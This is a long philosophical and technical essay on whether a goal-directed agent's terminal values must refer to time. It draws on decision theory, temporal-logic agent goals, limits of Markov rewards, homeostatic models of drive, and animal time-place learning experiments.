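# Does a Goal-Directed Agent Need Terminal Values That Refer to Time?

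## The question, and the places where time can enter a preference

A goal-directed agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to bring about, such as a person, an animal, a company or a chess program. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, describes such an agent by what it wants and what it believes. The agent wants some things as a means to others. The things it wants for their own sake are its terminal values, and philosophers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether these have to refer to time.

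Suppose an agent eats at 8:00, works at 10:00 and sleeps at 23:00. It declines a bed at 10:00 but accepts the same bed at 23:00. We could explain this by saying that the agent wants "food at 8:00, work at 10:00, sleep at 23:00". We could also say that it wants something simpler, such as "stay healthy and get a lot done", and that its hunger and tiredness account for the timetable. Both explanations fit the same day, at least if the day goes normally. To see whether they differ in any way that matters, we need a few distinctions that everyday talk of "wanting" tends to blur.

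### Ends, means and outcomes

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to bring about a terminal value. On the internet forums where much of this discussion takes place, the usage goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), he points out that English uses the same verb, "want", for a brother's wish that his sister survive pneumonia and for his wish to give her penicillin. If the brother came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her, but his wish for her to live doesn't depend on what he believes about penicillin.

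Instrumental values can therefore change quickly while terminal values stay the same. Yudkowsky gives the example of a shopper who pockets the car keys in order to drive to a supermarket that sells chocolate. The radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, so the shopper takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza by telephone. Within a minute, the shopper has stopped valuing the drive, the car and the keys, but still wants chocolate.

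A utility function makes this exact. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that higher numbers mark preferred outcomes. In the penicillin case, "sister lives" gets 1 and "sister dies" gets 0. Beliefs come in separately, as the probability of each outcome given each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

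Suppose she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. All of the drug's value comes from its effect on the probability of survival, so a change of belief about that effect is enough to eliminate that value.

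This has a direct bearing on breakfast. Yudkowsky describes people who think that an agent built only to spread its genes would starve unless someone also gave it a terminal value for eating food. It would not starve, since starved animals leave few descendants. Nobody needs a terminal value for opening car doors in order to get out of a car, either. So the bare fact that our agent eats at 8:00 does not show that it values eating for its own sake. (Nor does it show the opposite. Plenty of people seem to enjoy breakfast.)

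The Effective Altruism Forum post *distinctions when discussing utility functions* makes a similar distinction, but between two utility functions. The terminal one can be very short. The post's example assigns 5 to a unit of one's own happiness, 3 to a unit of a family member's and 1 to a unit of "interestingness in the universe". The other, which the post calls proximal, scores particular events by how much they would affect those terminal values, with −30 for an average headache and 10 for seeing a relative smile, and could in theory be endless. "Food at 8:00, sleep at 23:00" would fit on the proximal list, and the dispute is over whether anything like it must also appear on the terminal one.

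### Momentary states and histories

So far "outcome" has been vague, and much depends on what it covers. Yudkowsky questions his own definition by asking whether the sister's life is merely an instrumental value, since her brother would not save her if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He answers that in the simple formalism, outcomes do not lead to further outcomes. "She recovers, and then a black hole devours the Earth" is one outcome with one number. On that reading, an outcome includes everything that happens from the action onwards.

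A momentary state is how the world, including the agent's body, is at one instant, with the date left out. For example, the agent sits hungry at a table with a full bowl in front of it. A history is a whole sequence of momentary states with their dates, such as hungry at 8:00, fed by 8:30, at the desk at 10:00 and asleep at 23:00. The position of the hands on the kitchen clock is part of the momentary state, but the fact that it is 8:00 is not. If the clock has stopped, its hands may show the wrong time.

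Utility can be assigned to each stage or to the complete history. *Aggregating utility across time*, an essay on how to model a series of choices, describes the first approach. A chess player, for example, gets a large amount of utility on winning, and perhaps a little at move 23 because the position is new to her. Scoring the complete history is more permissive, because the score can depend on patterns that no single moment contains.

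People do seem to care about such patterns. The philosophical essay *Well-Being and Time* compares two lives with equal sums of momentary welfare, one that improves over time and one that declines. It claims that a person can reasonably rank the improving life higher, which would be impossible if a life's value were just the sum of its moments. A defender of the sum can reply that readers don't really believe the two sums are equal, so the case is not decisive. Collins gives more everyday examples in *Delayed gratification, spread and variation*, a text on behavioural economics. Some people who plan to see two friends, one over lunch and one at dinner, would rather see them on different days. And someone whose favourite meal is lasagna may still not want it every night for a week.

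None of these preferences mentions a date. The lasagna eater wants variety, but doesn't care in which week. An agent can care that work comes before sleep without caring whether either falls on a Monday. Valuing histories therefore differs from valuing dates, and "time-indexed terminal value" should refer only to a terminal value whose content mentions a date or hour. A participant in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a forum thread about an agent that makes cups and later paperclips, gives the example of a single goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". A utility function defined only on momentary states could not express this goal, because momentary states leave out the date. The function would have to be defined on histories, or at least on states with a date attached.

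### Four ways for time to get in

The evaluation time is when the agent compares its options. The outcome date is when the outcome being compared would happen, and "date" here includes the time of day. The delay is the outcome date minus the evaluation time. For example, going to bed at 23:00 has a delay of fifteen hours when evaluated at 8:00 and three hours when evaluated at 20:00. Any two of these quantities determine the third, which often causes confusion. As an agent waits for a fixed bedtime, its evaluation time and delay change together, so if its preference shifts, it may be hard to tell which change caused the shift.

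Time can enter a preference through the date of the outcome, and such a preference can stay the same over time. In the daily example, the agent would rather be asleep at 23:00 than at 10:00, and it gives the same answer whether you ask it at breakfast or at dinner. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a similar example about wine on day 10. What the person wants depends on which day is in question, but their present and later selves agree on whether wine on day 10 would be better than no wine.

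Time can also enter a preference through delay. Our agent would rather have breakfast in five minutes than in an hour, whether it is now 8:00, noon or midnight, so its preference depends on how far off the meal is rather than on the particular hour. Economists usually represent this with a discount function, which gives outcomes less weight the longer they are delayed.

Time can also enter a preference through the time of evaluation, and this third way is the most likely to look like a fault. At 22:00 the agent wants to be up at 7:00 the next morning, but at 7:00 it wants to stay in bed. The ranking has flipped, although the outcome date is the same in both comparisons. *Decision points and utility*, a blog post about this alarm-clock problem, notes that the usual explanation is discounting, then describes something else that changes in the morning. The blogger has never slept in for five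 minutes and then got up, and knows this at all times except in the five minutes after the alarm goes off. If this is right, part of what flips at 7:00 is a belief about what will happen next, so a changed ranking is not by itself evidence of changed terminal values.

The same caution applies to models of a whole day. In *Time-Dependent Utility in Activity and Travel Choice Behavior*, Gliebe and Kim (2010) propose that people update the utility of possible activities and trips as the day progresses, rather than accumulate it. That is a claim about evaluation time. But an updated utility for "go to the shop" could reflect either a new want or an empty fridge, since the word "utility" covers both. More radically, the utility function itself could be replaced at some point, as when a person comes to care about someone who used to be a stranger. Such a change of values raises problems of its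 own.

Finally, a preference may depend on a state that changes with time. Suppose an agent wants food at 8:00, when it is hungry, but not at 8:30, when it is full. The time is only a rough guide to its hunger. Hunger is part of the context, meaning everything other than the date that can alter a choice: bodily state, surroundings, beliefs, options and time remaining. In principle, we could test whether hunger explains the preference by feeding the agent at 7:30 and seeing whether it still wants breakfast at 8:00. If it no longer does, hunger was the reason. If it insists on eating at 8:00 however full it is, and has no further purpose in doing so, the hour itself seems to matter to it.

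In practice the four are hard to separate because they usually change together. At 23:00 it is late, the delay until sleep is short, the agent is evaluating from the end of its day, and it is tired. Experimenters can do better by varying the quantities deliberately. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gave subjects choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, with a design meant to distinguish the ways such choices can depend on time. At least half of the subjects were consistent over time, meaning that their ranking of two dated rewards did not depend on when they compared them. Dependence on the evaluation time is therefore common but far from universal.

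Theorists can confuse these notions too. Millner (2018) discusses a result that any group deciding about the future without a dictator must become inconsistent over time. He argues that the result rests on confusing consistency with two other properties, one of which requires preferences over the future to look the same in every "evaluation period". Similar confusion can arise about a single agent with a timetable, because "its preferences depend on time" could mean any of four things. Only a dependence on the outcome date gives the agent a terminal value whose content mentions a time.

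### May, usually does, or must

The claim that an agent has time-indexed terminal values also has three versions of different strength, and people who disagree about the claim are sometimes defending different versions.

The weakest version of the claim is that an agent can have terminal values that refer to time. One coherent example would establish this, and the goal of making cups and then paperclips is a candidate. A stronger version is that the agents we actually meet usually have such values. Establishing this would require evidence of what people or animals want for its own sake, which is difficult to get because the same timetable can come from a terminal value or an instrumental one. The strongest version is that an agent must have such values because it could not eat, work and sleep at sensible hours without them. This version is the easiest to refute, since the only counterexample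 needed is one possible agent that gets through its day sensibly with no date or hour in its terminal values.

There are three main views of the daily example.

On one view, the agent wants food at one hour and sleep at another, each for its own sake, so its terminal values must be indexed by time.

On another view, the agent's terminal values are fixed and don't refer to any date. Its context changes over the day, which changes the best means of serving those values.

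On the remaining view, the two descriptions are equivalent, because undated values with a richer account of the circumstances can express anything that dated values with a simple account can.

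## The case that an agent needs time-indexed terminal values

People who think that terminal values must refer to time usually start from an agent's daily routine. It works in the morning and sleeps at night, so it must want work in the morning and sleep at night. Nobody seems to have set this argument out carefully, so the version below is a reconstruction. Some forum discussions come close. *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, for instance, begins with its writer's admission that his utility function isn't constant. He would accept a loss of 50 units of utility today for one extra unit on every later day, but wonders what happens if he takes the loss and the function then changes tomorrow. He is worried about changing values, whereas the argument from daily behaviour is about a fixed utility function that refers to the time of day.

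### The argument step by step

1. The agent ranks its actions by the momentary states it expects them to produce.
2. At 10:00 and at 23:00 it is in the same state, with the same options, the same beliefs about where each option leads, and the same time remaining.
3. It therefore ranks the options the same way at both hours, and chooses the same action unless two options tie.
4. In fact it works at 10:00 and sleeps at 23:00.
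5. So it doesn't rank its actions by momentary states alone. Only the hour differs, so its terminal values must mention the hour.

Suppose an hour of work leads to a state worth 6 to the agent, and an hour in bed leads to a state worth 4. At 10:00 the agent works. At 23:00 the same options lead to the same states, still worth 6 and 4, so it works again. It will never go to bed unless we let the value of being in bed depend on the hour, for example 4 at 10:00 and 8 at 23:00.

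Ties matter because an agent that rated both options 6 could work at one hour and sleep at the other for no reason. Time remaining matters because a deadline affects what is worth starting. A painter who values only finished paintings, and needs three hours for each, will begin one with four hours left but not with one, even though she values paintings just as much in both cases.

The argument is valid up to the claim that the agent doesn't rank its actions by momentary states alone. The same inputs give the same ranking, so the first two premises can't both be true of an agent that behaves as step 4 describes. A defender of time-indexed values drops the first premise, but we could just as well drop the second and deny that the agent was in the same state at both hours. This denial is clearly right for a person or an animal on an ordinary day, since hunger and fatigue are part of the momentary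 state. The argument needs an unusual agent that goes to bed at 23:00 even though it is as fresh as it was at 10:00.

Even then, "the same state" needs some care. If it covers everything in the agent's head, the agent has the same idea of what time it is at both hours. It then couldn't act on the hour even if its values mentioned it. So the premise has to mean "the same apart from clocks and what the agent knows about the time". (Whether a clock should count as part of the state is a separate question, and an important one for anybody who thinks the two descriptions are equivalent.)

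The last step also has a gap, because two moments can have the same momentary state but different pasts. Perhaps the agent goes to bed at 23:00 because it has done its eight hours of work, and would have gone at 15:00 if it had started earlier. Its values would then refer to what it has done so far, not to any hour. We could conclude that the hour matters only if the two moments also had the same past, and nobody's 23:00 has the same past as their 10:00. So we can conclude only that the agent cares about something beyond momentary states.

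### Dates, order and variety

Particular goals support the conclusion better than timetables do. A traveller who wants to be at the station at 9:00 would count being there at 9:20 as a failure, even though standing on the platform could be exactly the same momentary state at both times. But the time is only a means for her, because she wants to be there when the train leaves. If she knew the train was running twenty minutes late, 9:20 would suit her equally well.

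Preferences about birthdays are harder to explain as instrumental. Someone who celebrates her birthday on 14 March may feel that a party on 21 March, with the same guests and the same cake, is slightly worse. She may have a further purpose, such as hearing from the friends who ring her on the day. But if she still prefers the 14th when nobody else knows about it and nothing else depends on it, her terminal value refers to a date, and this value is coherent.

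Such a value also doesn't have to change when the date arrives. A participant in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, the thread about cups and paperclips, compares that goal to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue after that. An agent filling this order would switch from green to blue when 2025 begins without any change in what it wants, because the date was in the order from the start.

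Other goals, like the lasagna eater's, are about variety and mention no date. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a forum post, describes two preferences that look alike. One person likes apples during the week and oranges at weekends. Another gets bored, and wants oranges if and only if they have eaten apples all week so far. In a normal week, both could eat an orange on Saturday. We could tell them apart by giving them only pears from Monday to Friday, because only the first would still want an orange on Saturday.

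A more general test is to shift every event in a history by the same amount of time. A terminal value is time-indexed only if some shift of this kind changes what the history is worth to the agent. If everything happens three days later, the history is worth just as much to somebody who only wants an orange after a long run of apples. It is worth less to somebody who wants oranges at the weekend, because they now get them on Tuesday and Wednesday. A birthday party loses something if we move it by a week, but not if we move it by exactly a year. No such shift affects goals about order and variety, so they aren't time-indexed. They still can't be satisfied by any single instant, because a snapshot of somebody holding an orange doesn't show what they ate last week.

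The same post raises a problem with describing changing tastes as a dated list. A person who wants apples today may falsely believe they will want apples tomorrow, when they will in fact want oranges. A list they wrote today would then have the wrong fruit for tomorrow. The post suggests that they may instead have a standing wish to follow whatever tastes they have at the time, which covers tomorrow's orange without naming a day or a fruit.

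### Goals written in temporal logic

Computer scientists who program software agents have had to define such goals exactly. Much of their work used achievement goals, which specify a state the agent should bring about. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) gives the example of a calendar assistant that has to book a meeting. Diaries change, so after booking it in everyone's diary, the assistant also has to keep the participants available until the meeting takes place, and find a new time if a key person drops out.

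They write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of states. It adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Another of the assistant's goals concerns travel:

(¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula means that somebody approves the budget at some moment, and the agent does not book travel at any moment before that.

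Yao, Alechina and Logan, in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024), use the same kind of formula for goals that combine reaching something with preserving something on the way. One of theirs concerns a battery:

F batt_full ∧ G ¬batt_empty

Here F means "at some moment", G means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and", so the formula is true if the battery is full at some moment and never empty. A run in which the charge goes from half to low to full makes the formula true, but one in which it goes from half to empty to full does not, even though both end with a full battery.

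Yao and colleagues attach utility to the goal itself, which is written as a formula, and the agent receives that utility when its sequence of states makes the formula true. If the goal contains "always", the agent receives the utility only in the last state, because until then a later state could still make the formula false.

The battery example shows that looking at the final state can't be enough. It is weaker evidence against valuing momentary states as such, because a penalty for every moment with an empty battery would do part of the same job. And these are languages for programmers. They establish that we can give an agent goals about whole runs, which is different from showing that anybody has such goals for their own sake. (The travel rule obviously serves the budget.)

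The formulas don't contain dates either. Both groups leave out the operator for "at the next moment", and Yao and colleagues say they do so because they don't want to assume anything about when the next moment comes. Moving an entire run three days later doesn't change whether any formula is true. A programmer could add a statement such as "it is 9:00" to the description of the state, but the logic doesn't require one.

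Dastani and colleagues' method turns a temporal goal into ordinary goals of achieving or maintaining some condition. The agent adopts these as they become relevant, so it doesn't consult the whole formula at every step. The calendar assistant first works towards a state in which the meeting is in the diary and everyone can come. It then adopts the goal of keeping them available until the meeting happens. Each goal is quite simple, but the agent pursues it because it is part of the longer sequence.

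### What a reward on states cannot capture

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on anything earlier. Such a function is close to a utility function on momentary states, except that it can also depend on actions. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks it can capture in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

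They consider three types of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The second is a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The third is a similar ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For each type, they prove that there is a task, in some environment, that no Markov reward captures. A reward normally counts as capturing a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the same total and every other policy earns less.

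One of their counterexamples has just two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. We can picture it as a day. The agent spends the morning in the garden and the afternoon in the kitchen, and can read or write in either place. It wants to do one of each and doesn't care which comes first. Let the rewards be:

- a for reading in the garden
- b for writing in the garden
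- c for reading in the kitchen
- d for writing in the kitchen

The two days the agent wants are worth a + d (read, then write) and b + c (write, then read). The two it wants to avoid are worth a + c and b + d. To capture the task, both of the first two sums must be greater than both of the others. This is impossible because each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d. Giving less weight to the afternoon doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d equally in both pairs. Abel and colleagues show that the task can't be captured with any discount or any rule about how actions lead from one state to another.

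In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why a Markov reward can't express this task. A Markov reward determines which actions are best in each state, and any policy that always picks one of these actions is optimal. If the four policies of always going north, south, east or west are all optimal, then all four directions are best on every square, so an agent that zigzags across the grid is also optimal.

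To estimate how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They don't give an overall figure, but the share of sets with a suitable reward was below 100% in nearly all cases, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The share was higher when acceptable policies could earn different totals as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. So the failures also occur outside specially built puzzles. But a random set of policies isn't a sample of what people or animals want, so we can infer little from these results about how many real agents have goals of this kind.

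Some of the failures have nothing to do with time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes cases like the reading and writing one from a case in which the only acceptable policy prescribes a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can make this policy better than a policy that differs only in that state. It would be odd to draw any conclusion about terminal values from this case.

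I think the theorem helps the argument from daily behaviour less than it may seem to when we apply it to a single agent. We can easily get an agent to walk in a straight line by rewarding every step north. But we can't use a Markov reward to make all four straight lines equally good and every zigzag worse. We therefore can't tell which sort of values an agent has just by watching it walk north, or by watching it work and then sleep. We would also need to know how it ranks the other ways its day could have gone.

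The theorem also supports letting values depend on the agent's past actions, which is different from time-indexing. In the example, the agent is always in the garden in the morning and in the kitchen in the afternoon, so the rewards a, b, c and d are already separate values for separate times of day. Writing the hour into them would add nothing. The agent needs the value of reading in the afternoon to depend on what it did in the morning.

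### Adding up stages or scoring the sequence

Adding up a separate utility for each stage leaves no room for this kind of dependence. *Aggregating utility across time* argues against adding up by comparing lives of different lengths. A long, barely tolerable life with eleven stages worth 1 each totals 11, while a short, happy life with a single stage worth 10 totals 10, so an agent that adds up stages has to prefer the long one. Subtracting the same amount from every stage normally makes no difference to what a utility function represents. But here, subtracting 2 reverses the ranking, because the long life drops to −11 and the short one only to 8.

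Averaging the stages avoids both problems but creates others. Suppose a happy life has six stages worth 10 each. If we add a miserable stage worth −5, the average is about 7.9. If we instead add three tolerable stages worth 3 each, it is about 7.7, so the life with the miserable ending has the higher average. The essay proposes assigning utility to the final stage together with everything that led up to it. This number represents how much the agent prefers that sequence to others, and it need not break down into values for the separate stages.

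When does it break down? *Separability*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, gives the exact condition. Represent a history as a list of what happens on each day. An agent's preferences are strongly separable if its ranking of two lists that differ on some days never depends on what happens on the days where they agree. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, for complete and transitive preferences, strong separability is what it takes for the value of a list to be a sum:

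V(day 1, day 2, …, day n) = V₁(day 1) + V₂(day 2) + … + Vₙ(day n)

(The theorem needs at least three days that matter to the agent, and a technical condition when there are uncountably many possibilities.)

The chapter's example of a reasonable preference that isn't separable is a taste for wine every now and then, but not every day. Whether wine on Thursday would be an improvement depends on whether the person also drinks it on Wednesday and Friday, so no sum of this form can represent the preference. This is true even though the functions V₁, V₂ and so on can differ, which lets the sum give each day its own dated values. For example, wine could be worth 5 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday.

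The chapter also gives a reply in defense of adding up values. If an agent's preferences aren't separable, the list of things it wants for their own sake may be incomplete. A person who prefers steady pleasure to fluctuating pleasure wants pleasure on each day and also wants it to be constant. Once the list includes constancy, the values may add up again. This repair seems fair, but constancy is a feature of the whole run of days, so the person still has a terminal value that concerns a history.

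The case for time-indexed values therefore succeeds for some agents, but it does not show that every agent must have them. An agent that wants variety or constancy for its own sake needs values over histories, and one that wants to celebrate on 14 March for its own sake needs those values to include a date as well. An agent that wants only to be as warm as possible at each moment needs neither histories nor dates in its values. To show that the agent that works at 10:00 and sleeps at 23:00 needs time-indexed values, we would still have to show that nothing relevant about it or its surroundings had changed in those thirteen hours.

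## The case that circumstances change and values do not

By 23:00, the agent is tired, has eaten twice since 10:00, and can no longer reach anyone at the office. Those who think terminal values are fixed say that changes like these explain why the agent acts differently at different times, so its terminal values need not refer to time. To make this convincing, they have to show that one unchanging value can produce a whole day of different actions, and that real animals and people work in roughly this way.

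### One value and a whole day

Let h be an agent's hunger and s its sleep pressure, meaning the need for sleep that builds up while it is awake. Suppose the agent wants to keep its discomfort low, where

discomfort = h² + s²

Eating lowers h by 3 and sleeping lowers s by 3, but neither h nor s can fall below 0. At 8:00 the agent has h = 4 and s = 1, so its discomfort is 16 + 1 = 17. Eating would reduce this to 1 + 1 = 2 and sleeping would reduce it to 16 + 0 = 16, so the agent eats. At 23:00 it has h = 1 and s = 5, so its discomfort is 1 + 25 = 26. Eating would reduce this to 0 + 25 = 25 and sleeping would reduce it to 1 + 4 = 5, so the agent sleeps.

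Squaring makes large needs more urgent than small ones. When hunger h is at least 3, a meal that lowers it by 3 is worth h² − (h − 3)² = 6h − 9, so each extra unit of hunger makes the same meal worth 6 more.

We can get the agent to work as well, by supposing that it also values a session of work at a constant 5. Its day then looks like this:

| Time | h | s | Gain from eating | Gain from sleeping | Gain from working | What it does |
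|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 5 | eats |
| 10:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | works |
| 23:00 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 21 | 5 | sleeps |

The same values apply in every row, and they don't refer to the time. On an ordinary day this agent behaves just like one that wants "food at 8:00, work at 10:00, sleep at 23:00". But if it has stayed up until morning and reaches 8:00 with h = 4 and s = 7, breakfast still gains 15 while sleep gains 33, so it goes to bed. The other agent would eat breakfast.

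This imaginary agent refutes the claim that, to behave sensibly over a day, an agent must have terminal values that refer to the time of day. The argument from daily behaviour doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the agent was in the same state at both hours. But the numbers were chosen to produce this result, so the example doesn't show whether any living thing resembles this agent.

### Bodily needs

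Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a general theory of this kind for animals. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. The theory represents the body's current state, H, as a point in a space with one dimension for each of these quantities. The ideal level of each quantity is its setpoint. An animal's "drive" is its distance from the setpoints:

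D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its setpoint, while n and m are constants that determine how strongly large deviations count. Our formula for discomfort is the case with n = 2, m = 1 and both setpoints at 0. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

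The table's gains from eating and sleeping are rewards in this sense. The function D stays the same all day, and a meal is worth more at one hour than at another only because H has changed.

Keramati and Gutkin assume that n > m > 1, so one need can reduce the reward from satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, for instance, a sleep that takes s from 3 to 0 is worth 9 to an agent that isn't hungry but only about 3.7 to one with h = 3. Under our simpler formula, h² + s², it would be worth 9 to both. Needs do seem to interact this way in animals. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

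A good fit of this sort doesn't show that animals want physiological balance for its own sake. They may instead want pleasant tastes and sensations, with the state of the body determining what is pleasant. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review of the psychology of reward, describes this effect, called alliesthesia: food is more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth when we are cold. On either account, what the animal wants for its own sake needn't refer to a particular time.

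A more direct test is to change the body suddenly and see whether the preference changes too. Robinson and Berridge did this with twelve rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). When one metal lever came out of the wall, the rat received a squirt of water in its mouth about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

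The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that cause a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in, and presented the levers the next day without liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. They had not tasted salt in the new state, so they couldn't have learned that it was now pleasant. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. A few days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

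The injection explains why the rats started seeking salt, and their recovery explains why they stopped, without any reference to days. Somebody who saw only their behaviour might have written down "avoid salt until Tuesday, seek it on Wednesday, avoid it from next Monday". Robinson and Berridge make a similar point with a fixed formula in which the attraction of a cue depends on what the animal has learned about it and on a factor that changes with the animal's bodily state.

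But Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats in the same state didn't work to obtain salt until they had tasted it again. Those rats seem to have relied on a memory of how bad the salt had been. So an animal's actions can lag behind its needs, and an observer could mistake the outdated estimate behind the lag for a difference in values.

### What the hour makes available

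An agent's needs can stay the same while its beliefs about its options change. Suppose our agent has h = 4 at both 11:00 and noon, and the canteen normally opens at noon. Going there gains 15 if the canteen is open and nothing if it is shut. At 11:00 the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is open, so the expected gain is 1.5. Working gains 5, so the agent stays at its desk. At noon it puts the chance at 90%, which raises the expected gain to 13.5, so it goes to lunch. The agent uses the time only as evidence of whether the canteen is open.

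Beliefs about the body's future can have similar effects. Injections of alcohol lower an animal's temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, and over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animal's temperature rose above normal. The animal had learned to correct for the disturbance before it happened. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this by simulating an agent that adds up the discounted reductions in drive over the 24 hours after its action. Such an agent might well eat at 18:00 without being hungry, because it expects to be hungry during a night shift.

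The clearest evidence that animals use the time of day in this way comes from birds. *Circadian clocks and memory* (Mulder, Gerkema and Van der Zee, 2013) reviews this research, including an experiment on garden warblers that Herbert Biebach and his co-workers published in 1989. Each warbler lived alone in a cage connected to four feeding rooms. During each three-hour quarter of the twelve hours of daylight, only one room had food. Whenever a bird entered a room, all the rooms closed for five minutes, so a bird that chose wrongly had to wait before trying again. Within ten days, the birds chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a bird choosing at random. They kept to the same pattern when all four rooms were open and had food.

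Mulder and colleagues discuss three ways in which an animal could do this without knowing the time of day. It could use a cue such as the temperature, it could remember the order of the rooms, or it could measure how long ago the lights came on. Later experiments addressed these alternatives:

- To test whether the warblers followed a fixed route, Krebs and Biebach (1989), in *Time‐Place Learning by Garden Warblers (Sylvia borin)*, kept them out of one room at its usual time, either from 6:00 to 10:00 or from 12:00 to 16:00. If the birds had been following a route, they should have gone to the blocked room next and been late for every room after that. In fact their visits for the rest of the day happened at the normal times, apart from a tendency to try the day's first room after the morning block.
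- Biebach, Falk and Krebs (1991), in *The Effect of Constant Light and Phase Shifts*, kept warblers in constant dim light with food always available, and the birds' pattern lasted for at least a day.
- Starlings in a similar cage kept up their pattern for almost a week in constant light, according to Mulder and colleagues, who regard this as conclusive evidence of an internal clock.

It is simpler to say that a warbler always wants food and believes that the food moves than to say that it wants to be in room A at 7:00 and room B at 10:00. The birds kept moving even when every room had food, but this is weak evidence for time-indexed values, because a bird that has spent ten days learning that the other rooms are empty at 10:00 has no reason to check them. A better test would be to show the bird that all the rooms have food, wait for it to learn this, and see whether it still changes rooms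 on schedule.

Experiments with rats also suggest that animals track the hour as a means to something else. Mulder and colleagues describe rats that learned which feeding place was right at which time if they had to climb to the food, but not if they could walk to it. In a swimming task, well-fed rats failed to learn that a platform moved between morning and afternoon, but they succeeded when the experimenters made swimming harder by fitting them with weights. An animal that valued being in a certain place at a certain hour for its own sake shouldn't need a penalty for mistakes. (The experimenters didn't rule out that these rats were remembering the order of the sessions instead of the time.)

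The time of day can also be a sign of danger. In *Implicit time-place conditioning alters Per2 mRNA expression selectively in striatum* (2018), Shrestha, Šuchmanová and colleagues gave mice mild shocks in a particular place at one of two times of day, eight hours apart. The mice later avoided the place only when tested at the time of day when they had been trained. Presumably they disliked shocks just as much at the other time, but didn't expect any.

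### How much time is left

Deadlines can make an agent's choices change from day to day even if its needs and its beliefs about the world don't. For example, suppose a woman is moving abroad in three days and has a bicycle to sell. One buyer comes each day and offers £100, £80 or £40 with equal probability. If she refuses an offer, that buyer doesn't come back. She wants as much money as possible on average, and an unsold bicycle is worth nothing to her.

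We can find her best plan by starting from the last day and working backwards.

1. On day 3 she should accept anything. Before she hears the offer, she can expect (100 + 80 + 40) / 3 = £73.33.
2. On day 2 she should accept an offer only if it is better than the £73.33 she can expect by waiting. She accepts £100 or £80 and refuses £40, so the day is worth (100 + 80 + 73.33) / 3 = £84.44.
3. On day 1 she compares each offer with £84.44. She accepts £100 and refuses both £80 and £40.

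She therefore turns down £80 on the first day and takes it on the second, and she accepts £40 only on the third. Her utility function is just the amount of money she ends up with, though someone watching might think that she was becoming greedier for cash, or that she wanted "£100 on Monday, £80 on Tuesday, anything on Wednesday". If the airline postpones her flight by a week, she will refuse £40 on Wednesday, because her choice depends on how many buyers are still to come.

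### Skills, prices and past consumption

Economists have applied the idea of fixed values to changes in behaviour that take years. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("There Is No Disputing About Tastes", 1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On their account, people use market goods such as concert tickets, along with time and skill, to produce the things they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. When people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in how much money and time people need to produce these things.

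Music is one of Stigler and Becker's main examples. Suppose a person always gets 3 units of enjoyment from an hour of gardening, while the units she gets from an hour of music equal her skill as a listener. When her skill is 2, she spends most of her free time gardening. But each hour of music she hears makes her a slightly better listener, and once her skill reaches 5, she spends her free time on music instead. She would probably say she has come to like music more, but Stigler and Becker would say that she always wanted enjoyment and now gets more of it from each hour of music.

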